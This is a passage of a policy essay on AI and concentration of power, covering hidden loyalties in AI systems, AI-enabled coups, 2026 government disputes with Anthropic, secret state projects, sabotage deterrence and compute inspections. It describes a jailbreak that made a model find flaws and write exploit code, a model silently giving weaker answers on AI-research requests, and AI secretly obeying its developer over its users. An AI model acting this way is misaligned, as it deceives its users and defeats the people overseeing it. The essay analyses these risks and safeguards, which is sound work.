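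Hidden loyalties would be hardest to detect if one company were far ahead of the rest. Only that company would understand its systems well enough to inspect them, and it might use AI inspectors with the same hidden loyalty.

### Sole access to decisive abilities

A group with much better AI than everyone else might be able to abuse it without selling anything to the army. It could hack the army's robots, disabling some and commanding the others. It could also design new weapons and make them in automated factories, with no workers to raise the alarm. Davidson and colleagues calculate that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as a human brain.

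The group would not have to defeat the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though they have been rare in stable democracies.

The developer of a new frontier model has exclusive access to it at first. Anthropic's early lead with Claude Mythos Preview was nowhere near enough to take over a country, since armies still consist mostly of people and competitors were only months behind. A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI research sped up enough for the leading company to make years of progress in that time.

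The possibility of a coup is the most uncertain part of the argument. A coup would require a large lead in AI, systems that reliably obeyed the plotters, and rivals and officials who failed to notice in time. Davidson and colleagues still call the risk "alarmingly high", but think countermeasures could make it very low if people start work on them early enough.

### Deaths from states and from terrorists

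People who fear monopoly more than misuse can cite the history of mass killing by governments. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database records roughly 400,000 deaths in terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2017. On these figures, governments killed more than 200 times as many people per year as terrorists did.

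Both totals are rough, and they cover different periods. Many historians think Rummel's total is much too high, partly because the figures for the Soviet Union and China are uncertain. But even if he overstated the deaths tenfold, governments would still have killed over 20 times as many people per year as terrorists did. Governments also prevent a great deal of violence, which neither total measures. The worst killings mostly took place under rulers nobody could remove, so the record is stronger evidence against unchecked power than against government itself.

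The comparison is a poor guide to the future, because AI might give terrorists means they have lacked. AI might also let states carry out mass killings without the cooperation of thousands of people.

### Would a completely secure ruler be kinder?

The forum essay that favoured having a single holder of superintelligence blamed past rulers' cruelty on fear of rivals and a desire for labour and land. In a 2026 debate with the essay's author, a critic replied that King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly during the same reign, and concluded that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. But Leopold profited from Congolese labour, so his case fits the essay's explanation too.

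The critic was more persuasive about the advice a ruler would get from AI. A ruler would probably choose an AI that never second-guessed him, and could then become deluded with nobody to contradict him. Nothing would force him to ask a superintelligence for the truth or accept its answer, though the essay predicts that a secure ruler would grow wiser by doing so.

Giving the AI to several rulers might be no better for everyone else. The critic expects the rulers to compete, and those who spend the least on ordinary people to win. The essay argues that such a struggle would be brief, and that even 1% of a vastly richer economy would make people better off than ever. But people would then depend entirely on the rulers' generosity, with no way to demand their share.

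The two agreed that it would be better either to build AI that acts on good values instead of obeying particular people, or not to build superintelligence at all. The essay's author also accepted that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. That makes it risky to rely on the character of a ruler, especially one nobody could ever remove.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Two disputes in 2026 showed how much power governments and AI companies already have, long before AI could stage a coup. In the first, the US government cut off public access to a widely used model in one evening.

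Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners on 9 June. On 12 June it received an export control order barring foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, from using both models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so the company cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

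The government cited national security. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service and also builds its own models. The researchers had used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk.

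Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. But it also reported that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, had tested the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

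The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the department dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. It also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but blocked harmless coding requests more often. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

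The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best product before showing the company written evidence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic, which supports a legal power to block unsafe models, objected that this order had not followed a fair and transparent process. Such a power can be valuable. If the jailbreak had given everyone Mythos 5's full hacking ability, the order could have prevented serious harm, whereas no government could have recalled published weights.

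According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. They lost it without warning because of a dispute they could not see or influence.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had used its own power over users when Fable 5 silently gave weaker answers to some requests about AI development, the practice Andy Konwinski objected to. Researchers knew about it only because Anthropic had disclosed it in a long safety document. Without that disclosure, a customer who got a poor answer would have had little way of knowing why. Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Fortune). Fortune also reported that Jeremy Howard suggested the reverse: the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could.

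### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

In the other dispute, Anthropic tried to limit what the American government could do with its AI, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. The second point is a serious weakness in any rule that permits whatever is lawful, because laws often leave an activity unregulated when it used to take too many people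 to be practical.

On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

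The courts have disagreed about the penalties. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views. The judge held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish the company for speaking out.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic argued that the ruling left companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, and asked the full court to rehear the case (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026)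 thought in November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The fear that the appeals court accepted resembles the fear of hidden loyalties, since a supplier could build an AI that obeys the supplier over the army. In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. If that is right, the Pentagon has the same reason to inspect every supplier's models.

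The case also shows how little control a supplier may have. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in its contract. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. Hegseth's objection to a private veto over the armed forces was reasonable, because nobody elected Anthropic. But if companies may not set such limits, legislatures and courts must, and they need to be able to find out what the military is doing.

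### Several developers

Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not give anyone control of the whole force. Rival systems could also monitor one another. For the same reason, Davidson and colleagues would avoid merging AI developers into a single national project unless other dangers made it necessary. The protection fails if every supplier uses the same company's AI to design its robots, because the robots might share a hidden loyalty or a security flaw.

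Competition protects much less well against a government that wants obedient AI. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth could turn to suppliers that hadn't raised the same concerns. Only a rule that applied to all suppliers would have removed that option.

There can be several AI developers even if none of them releases open weights. Open-weight models could still help, because a court or legislature could use them to check a closed system's advice without asking its developer's permission.

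### Audits for hidden loyalties

An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would need to examine the model's weights, its training data, the code used to train it and the record of changes to that code. A developer can give an auditor all of this without publishing anything. Publishing only the weights would leave out much of this evidence.

Open weights help people confirm that they are using the model the auditor examined. The auditor can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights, and anyone with a copy can check that it matches. Customers of a closed service cannot do this, and Fable 5's silent switch to a weaker model shows why they might want to. An independent inspector with access to the company's machines could check for them.

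Audits also have to cover models a company uses only internally, since these may build the systems it later sells. By the time an army tests a robot, a hidden loyalty may have passed through several generations of models and become very hard for tests to detect.

### Rules that bind leaders

Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into them. They could also record what senior executives ask the systems to do, and have several people review the records. Armies could make sure no one person commands enough robots to stage a coup.

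The people these rules restrain may be able to change them. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how hard a government can push against just two restrictions. Davidson and colleagues reply that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even rules that a leader could eventually remove would prevent some attempts. This is plausible where removing a rule requires many people to cooperate, but such rules offer little protection from a determined leader whose party controls the legislature and the courts.

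Open weights would make rules built into the model harder to enforce, since anyone with a copy can remove them with further training. An army that held a closed model's weights and had the necessary skill could do the same, so the rules also need legal force and outside inspection.

### Shared control and guaranteed access

Requiring several officials to approve important orders would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. Davidson and colleagues also suggest letting a court veto unlawful orders, and fitting robots with an off-switch that works whatever the AI decides. These safeguards don't require open weights, but an army may need to act before several officials can agree, and a committee with the final say over every AI system could itself seize power.

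Davidson and colleagues propose guaranteed access to AI's skills in strategy and persuasion, so that a ruler would not have much better advice than everyone else. These skills would be public wherever possible. Where that was too dangerous, opposition parties, auditors and others would get the same access as the head of state. Davidson and colleagues would limit access to AI's ability to design weapons and have several government bodies oversee its use. Even people deeply worried about monopoly can therefore oppose publishing the most dangerous models.

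Even users who have been promised access to a model depend on whoever can withdraw it. Under the order of June 2026, one government department immediately cut off foreign users, which caused everyone else to lose access too. A law could require a judge's approval before the government did this again, except in a short emergency. A legislature could also protect itself from a sudden shutdown by keeping a copy of a model's weights and running it on its own machines, without giving copies to the public.

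Ordinary citizens and foreign organisations would still depend on the company and the government that controlled the service. For them, open weights are the only one of these safeguards that neither the company nor the government can revoke, provided they have the hardware to run the model. But open weights only give them access to models that have already been published, and a ruler or executive planning to seize power would be using a better one.

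## Secret development by states with unclear intentions

When a government trains a powerful model in secret, nobody outside can check whether the model is safe, so other countries may first hear of it through an accident. They can't tell whether the government wants it for defence, repression or conquest, and they can't prepare for it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, software makers learned what kind of attack to expect, though very few could use the model, and they would have had no such warning if a model with the same abilities had been kept secret.

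Rival governments face the same uncertainty, and their reaction can be as dangerous as the secret project itself.

### Why rivals assume the worst

Scholars of international relations speak of a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel threatened, and their response leaves everyone less safe. With secret AI, this could happen as follows:

1. A state starts a secret AI project because it fears falling behind.
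2. A rival notices signs of it, such as unusual chip purchases or scientists who stop publishing, but can't find out what the project is for.
3. The rival's leaders reason that overreacting to a harmless project would waste money, while ignoring a hostile one could cost them their country. They therefore plan for a hostile one.
4. They speed up their own work, hide it and skip safety tests to save time.
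5. The state that started first takes this as proof that its fears were justified, and speeds up too.

Secret development can start an arms race even if neither state wants a war. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one.

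A small model shows how little suspicion it takes to start a race. Suppose a state values the possible outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented, and higher is better for that state):

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | −20 |
| **State builds** | 8 | −5 |

This state likes mutual restraint best, so it would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. If q is the probability it assigns to the rival building in secret, holding back is worth 10 − 30q on average and building is worth 8 − 13q. Building is the better choice once q exceeds 2/17, or about 12%. The state may therefore build even when it believes its rival probably isn't building.

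Such a race also makes accidents more likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues note that before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than one in ten of losing control of their own system to avoid falling behind a rival.

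### Deterrence by sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a voluntary halt is unlikely to solve this problem. Armies want the abilities that a halt would forbid, and without verification each side would keep working for fear that the other was doing so in secret. The paper proposes relying instead on the mutual threat of sabotage, which it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

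"Superintelligence Strategy" describes escalating steps a state could take against a rival's AI project, starting with espionage. The state could then turn to covert sabotage, using hackers or bribed insiders to tamper with training data or weights so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

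Hendrycks and colleagues think states could not easily protect a project from rivals. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could still sabotage it while it was being built. States would therefore expect to lose any project that seriously frightened a rival, and might not start one.

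Sabotage only works against a project the saboteur knows about. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, succeeded because its makers knew in detail which industrial controllers the plant used and how its machines were arranged. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Stuxnet as a model, and argues that spying on most AI companies would take only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service. That may be true of companies, but a military laboratory that feared sabotage would probably not let its staff use either.

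A government also has to know when to act. It can't tell from a data centre's size how capable the model inside is. If it waits for clear proof, the rival may already have finished training and stored copies of the weights elsewhere, and bombing the data centre would then achieve much less.

Training runs often fail without sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts this as an advantage, because these failures hide covert attacks. But for the same reason, an attacker may not know whether its sabotage worked, and the victim of an ordinary fault may blame a rival and retaliate.

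Deterrence could encourage secrecy, since a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its project or divide it among many sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage also gives rivals leverage to demand inspections. States that wanted to run ordinary AI services without being attacked could let inspectors in, as the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed planes over one another's territory. They would also build large data centres far from cities and agree in advance which acts belonged on which step of the escalation ladder.

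Deterrence by sabotage is plausible between two states that can already see most of each other's large projects. It is much weaker against a project that nobody has found, and the security dilemma is worst when projects are hidden. It therefore depends on good intelligence or inspections and cannot replace them.

### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. It then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

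Western governments suspected a breach but learned the programme's scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had long believed the Americans were secretly continuing it.

A state can therefore break a treaty on a huge scale for well over a decade, conceal a fatal accident and persuade its own scientists that the other side is cheating too. The case is weaker evidence of how easily a state could hide AI, because equipment for growing anthrax looks much like vaccine equipment and needs little electricity, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power.

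### British intelligence and public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secret messages over an open network, and online shopping and banking rely on it for much of their security. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented it between 1970 and 1974, but the agency kept their work classified until 1997. By then it was widely used, because American academics had developed the main ideas independently and published them between 1976 and 1978.

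GCHQ kept its discovery secret for more than two decades, but outsiders caught up within a few years, without knowing they had been behind. If AI research follows the same pattern, a state could hold an important discovery without anyone noticing, but could not count on being the only one to have it for long.

The comparison calls for some caution. GCHQ's invention mainly protects messages, and the agency made little use of it, so nobody suffered much from being a few years behind. A hidden lead in hacking or weapons design could do lasting damage in that time. On the other hand, GCHQ needed only a few gifted mathematicians, while private companies now employ many of the best AI researchers and own most of the chips, so a state would find it harder to get years ahead without their help.

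### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. According to *The Washington Post*, the agency used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, after the agency learned that someone had stolen the exploit. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts.

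The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for years, which left users exposed, and then the secret got out. This is evidence against assuming that a dangerous ability is safe with a government.

Earlier disclosure would not have saved everyone, because most of WannaCry's victims had not installed a patch that had been available for two months. A frontier model's weights are also harder to steal unnoticed than an exploit, because they can fill more than a terabyte, while an exploit is a small file. But a stolen model would be harder to deal with afterwards. Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue used, while no comparable fix exists for a model that can keep finding new flaws.

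### A secret model for one army

Dario Amodei suggested in July 2026 that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army, for use in drones, and to its security ministry, for surveillance and repression. In the same statement, Anthropic argued that China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips, which is the company's main reason for supporting chip controls.

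The fear is reasonable, since China's government closely controls its companies and already uses AI to watch its citizens. But a government that represses its own people doesn't necessarily plan to attack others, and Chinese officials can describe the United States in similar terms. American intelligence agencies used Claude for years under contracts that the public could not read. From China's perspective, the early access that Mark Zuckerberg proposed in Meta's essay would give the American government the world's strongest models first, and China would have no way to check how it used them.

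Chip controls have the same drawback. They may well delay a secret Chinese project, but they also give China's leaders grounds to believe that the United States intends to stay ahead permanently, and so more reason to hide whatever they build.

### What METR was allowed to publish

Companies also keep important work from the public, and the best-documented case in 2026 concerned Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff saw internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

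*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

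METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot judge most of that evidence for themselves. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material.

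Even the evidence outsiders can see depends on models they cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Data on internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

Anthropic invited the investigation, which makes it more open than any secret state project is likely to be. A foreign government reading METR's report would still learn that an American company's AI was speeding up its own improvement, but would not learn how, or how soon the process might go further. Partial knowledge like this leads rivals to plan for the worst. Publishing everything might not calm them, though, because knowing a competitor's progress can also make a race more dangerous.

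### The unpublished discoveries about cryptography

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They did not identify the encryption or the companies, or say how serious the weakness was, but they said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA nevertheless urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

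Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that one such discovery was new and valid. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

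The agencies have a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing the method now could help attackers read messages that are not yet protected. Replacing encryption across a whole country takes years. A presidential order from June gives American agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most valuable systems. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses the newer encryption, according to Whitehouse, so the danger should shrink as the rest switches.

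Still, the phrase "the domain of national security" implies that states may be able to use the discovery. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. An American or British agency that knew of a weakness could store other countries' messages in the same way, and the public can't tell whether one is doing so. The agencies have at least handled this better than the NSA handled EternalBlue, since they told people to change their systems before any known theft or attack.

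Foreign governments now know that AI has found a real weakness in encryption that people rely on. They have to assume that American agencies know how to exploit it, and they have a reason to use their own models to look for it. The announcement may therefore speed up the rediscovery that secrecy is supposed to delay.

Anthropic was more open about its own research on a different family of encryption. It showed the results to outside cryptographers and the government, then published them that same week. Experts could then point out that the attack needed quantum computers that don't yet exist and did not affect RSA, a widely used older system. Nobody outside the agencies can assess the unpublished discoveries in this way.

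### Whether open release helps

Publishing a model's weights reveals nothing about the models a state is hiding. A release by Meta or Moonshot will not lead an army to disclose its own secret system.

Open release can still help people prepare. A country without its own frontier developers can use a strong open-weight model to find weaknesses in its power grid before a hostile state does. Defenders can also treat the best published models as the minimum that a secret programme could have. If they can't withstand attacks that use GLM-5.3, they know they can't withstand attacks that use whatever an intelligence agency has.

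Published Chinese models give American and British testers good evidence of what Chinese companies can do. If Beijing ended these releases, foreign governments would know less about Chinese AI and would probably fear it more. But a company may withhold its best model, and a secret military project may be better or worse than anything a company has.

Publishing models also helps hidden programmes, which can remove the safeguards, train the models further on classified material and avoid most of the expense of starting from nothing. Z.ai used only further training to make GLM-5.3 much better at hacking, so a state could probably improve a published model's military abilities with a much smaller and less visible effort than the original training took.

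Smaller states that lack the chips to train a frontier model would gain most from openly released models, while the United States and China would gain least, since each can turn to leading developers at home. Open release is therefore most useful against secret programmes when the published models are good enough to help defenders but add little to what a state could already build. Publishing the most capable models would help secret programmes more, and would still not reveal them to outsiders.

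### Reporting duties for internal models

Governments could require developers to report on powerful models before releasing them, and on those they never release. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state keeps the summaries confidential.

A company's own account may be too reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could make this assessment because it had seen a private version of the report and other internal data. Reporting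 duties are much more useful if an independent reviewer can check the reports against such data.

Voluntary arrangements let the company decide who has access. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Anthropic also refused a British parliamentary committee's request for METR's unredacted report. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

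The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. This is persuasive, because a legislature can learn whether a danger exists without showing competitors how to reproduce the work. A leak becomes more likely as more people see the material, but a few members and cleared advisers could read it under supervision. Britain has little power over an American company, but the US Congress could issue a subpoena, as Mowshowitz urges.

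Reporting laws would not expose a foreign army's secret model, because they bind companies in countries that enforce them, and governments tend to exempt their own classified work. They are mainly useful against state secrecy at home, where elected representatives can use them to learn what a company has built before an army or intelligence agency becomes its only customer.

### Whistleblowers

People inside a secret project can reveal what satellites and treaties miss, as Pasechnik did. A law can make this easier by protecting staff from dismissal or prosecution and giving them a safe way to report. SB 53 forbids companies to punish employees for reporting catastrophic dangers, but it mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who happened to discover a hidden military use might not be protected.

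American intelligence staff can take urgent concerns to an inspector general, who passes them to Congress. That lets them report an illegal programme without publishing its technical secrets. An engineer in an authoritarian state has no equivalent protection and would have to flee abroad. Other governments could offer such people asylum and money, as they have for nuclear and biological scientists.

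However, whistleblowers are unpredictable. Biopreparat ran for about fifteen years before Pasechnik left. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people, so fewer will be in a position to object.

### Finding covert data centres and training runs

Training leaves physical traces. A rough calculation shows how large they are. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and does roughly 400 trillion useful calculations a second in training. Beijing's draft export rules treat 10^26 calculations as the mark of a very large training run. A project could reach that total in several ways:

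| Chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10^26 calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 10 months |
| 5,000 | 7.5 megawatts | 19 months |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes, and it needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects that satellites would easily spot a giant government compound in the American desert. A site with 5,000 chips, about the number in the $160 million smuggling case that Gomes cites, could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre. A state willing to wait could therefore hide a training run of this size, but newer frontier models probably need several times as much computation, and a run that takes years would be out of date by the time it finished.

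Governments can also look for missing chips. Only a few factories make the best ones, so records of sales and deliveries could show that thousands had disappeared. This gets harder as China makes more of its own chips.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its owner does there, because one used to train a model for drones looks much the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to check whether the records matched the training the owner had declared.

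Inspectors can check a small sample of the chips. If a forbidden run uses a share f of the chips and inspectors check k chips at random, their chance of finding at least one that it used is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. For a run on 10% of the chips, 44 checks give a 99% chance. For a run on 1%, it takes 459. But inspectors can't catch a run this way if it uses only chips that the owner never declared, so they also need a reliable count of all the chips.

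States may refuse to let foreign inspectors see military code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules. They call the idea speculative. Both sides would first have to trust the inspector, which could secretly favor whoever built it.

Imperfect inspections can ease the security dilemma. In the model above, a state starts building once it thinks the chance of a secret rival project exceeds about 12%. Suppose it initially puts that chance at 25%, and inspectors find nothing, though they would detect a real project 80% of the time. The estimated chance falls to (0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75), or about 6%, so the state can hold back. If the inspectors would detect only half of all real projects, it falls only to about 14%, and the state still builds.

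Nobody has yet set up such inspections for AI. The British government told Parliament on 3 December that it wants international agreement on four "key guardrails", and that AISI would publish details of new technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami (*USA: Anthropic*, Reed and Elmore, 2026). Amodei wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. The US government would find such a limit hard to keep if it suspected that a Chinese laboratory was secretly ignoring it, and China would have the same doubt about American laboratories.

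## Do open weights spread power?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a large one takes expensive chips, and a few companies own most of them. Dario Amodei argued in his August 2026 exchange with Gavin Baker that this limits what openness can achieve. He expects AI to concentrate power because of the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more compute. He accepts that open weights help somewhat, but thinks they only move some of the power to whoever has the most chips, which he takes to be roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps their hardware suppliers.

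Amodei's company sells closed models, so it benefits if people think open ones achieve little. But his objection rests on facts about who has the chips and what a large model costs to run.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the chips' calculating speed.

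The best-known AI developers own very little of this hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic therefore depends on two companies that build competing models.

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI's share was 10–15% of the world's working supply, and the five together probably used less than half of it (Epoch AI).

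That is the best evidence against Amodei's objection. While a model's weights are private, only the developer and the customers it accepts can use compute to run the model. Once the weights are public, everyone who owns or rents the rest of the world's compute can run it too, including companies and governments that could never have trained it. Publication therefore spreads power beyond the frontier laboratories. However, much of the remaining compute is already used for other work, such as choosing advertisements for Google and Meta, and Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories' share of compute may grow.

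### How many copies each can run

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights. At one byte each, they fill about 744 gigabytes, far more than one chip can hold. Spheron, which rents out chips, recommends a machine with eight Nvidia H200s, which together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Compressing the weights to half a byte each reduces the number of chips needed to four, but can make a model less accurate.

On 27 November 2026, Spheron charged $38.96 an hour for an eight-chip machine, or about $341,000 for a year of continuous use. A giant cloud company that owns its chips pays about $1.22 per H200 per hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.2 · Performance per Dollar*, or about $85,000 a year for eight. The prices date from different months, and renters can often negotiate discounts, but the gap suggests that a large owner can run about four copies of a model for what a small renter pays to run one.

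The table below uses Spheron's price and Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute. The two budgets are invented.

| Who | Resources | Hardware | Copies of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $5,000 a year | One rented machine for 128 hours | One, for about two and a half hours a week |
| A university | $2 million a year | Five rented machines all year | 5 |
| A company the size of OpenAI | 1.74 million H100-equivalents | About 218,000 groups of eight chips | About 218,000 |

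The company's figure is an upper limit. H100-equivalents measure speed, not memory, so some groups of eight chips could not hold the model. The company also needs chips for research and training. But even with half its chips, it could run over 20,000 times as many copies as the university, and it would also have a better model of its own to run.

Open models are much more affordable when people share a copy, because one copy can answer many people's requests at once. A thousand people could keep a copy running all year for about $340 each. Companies that host open models divide the cost among their customers in the same way.

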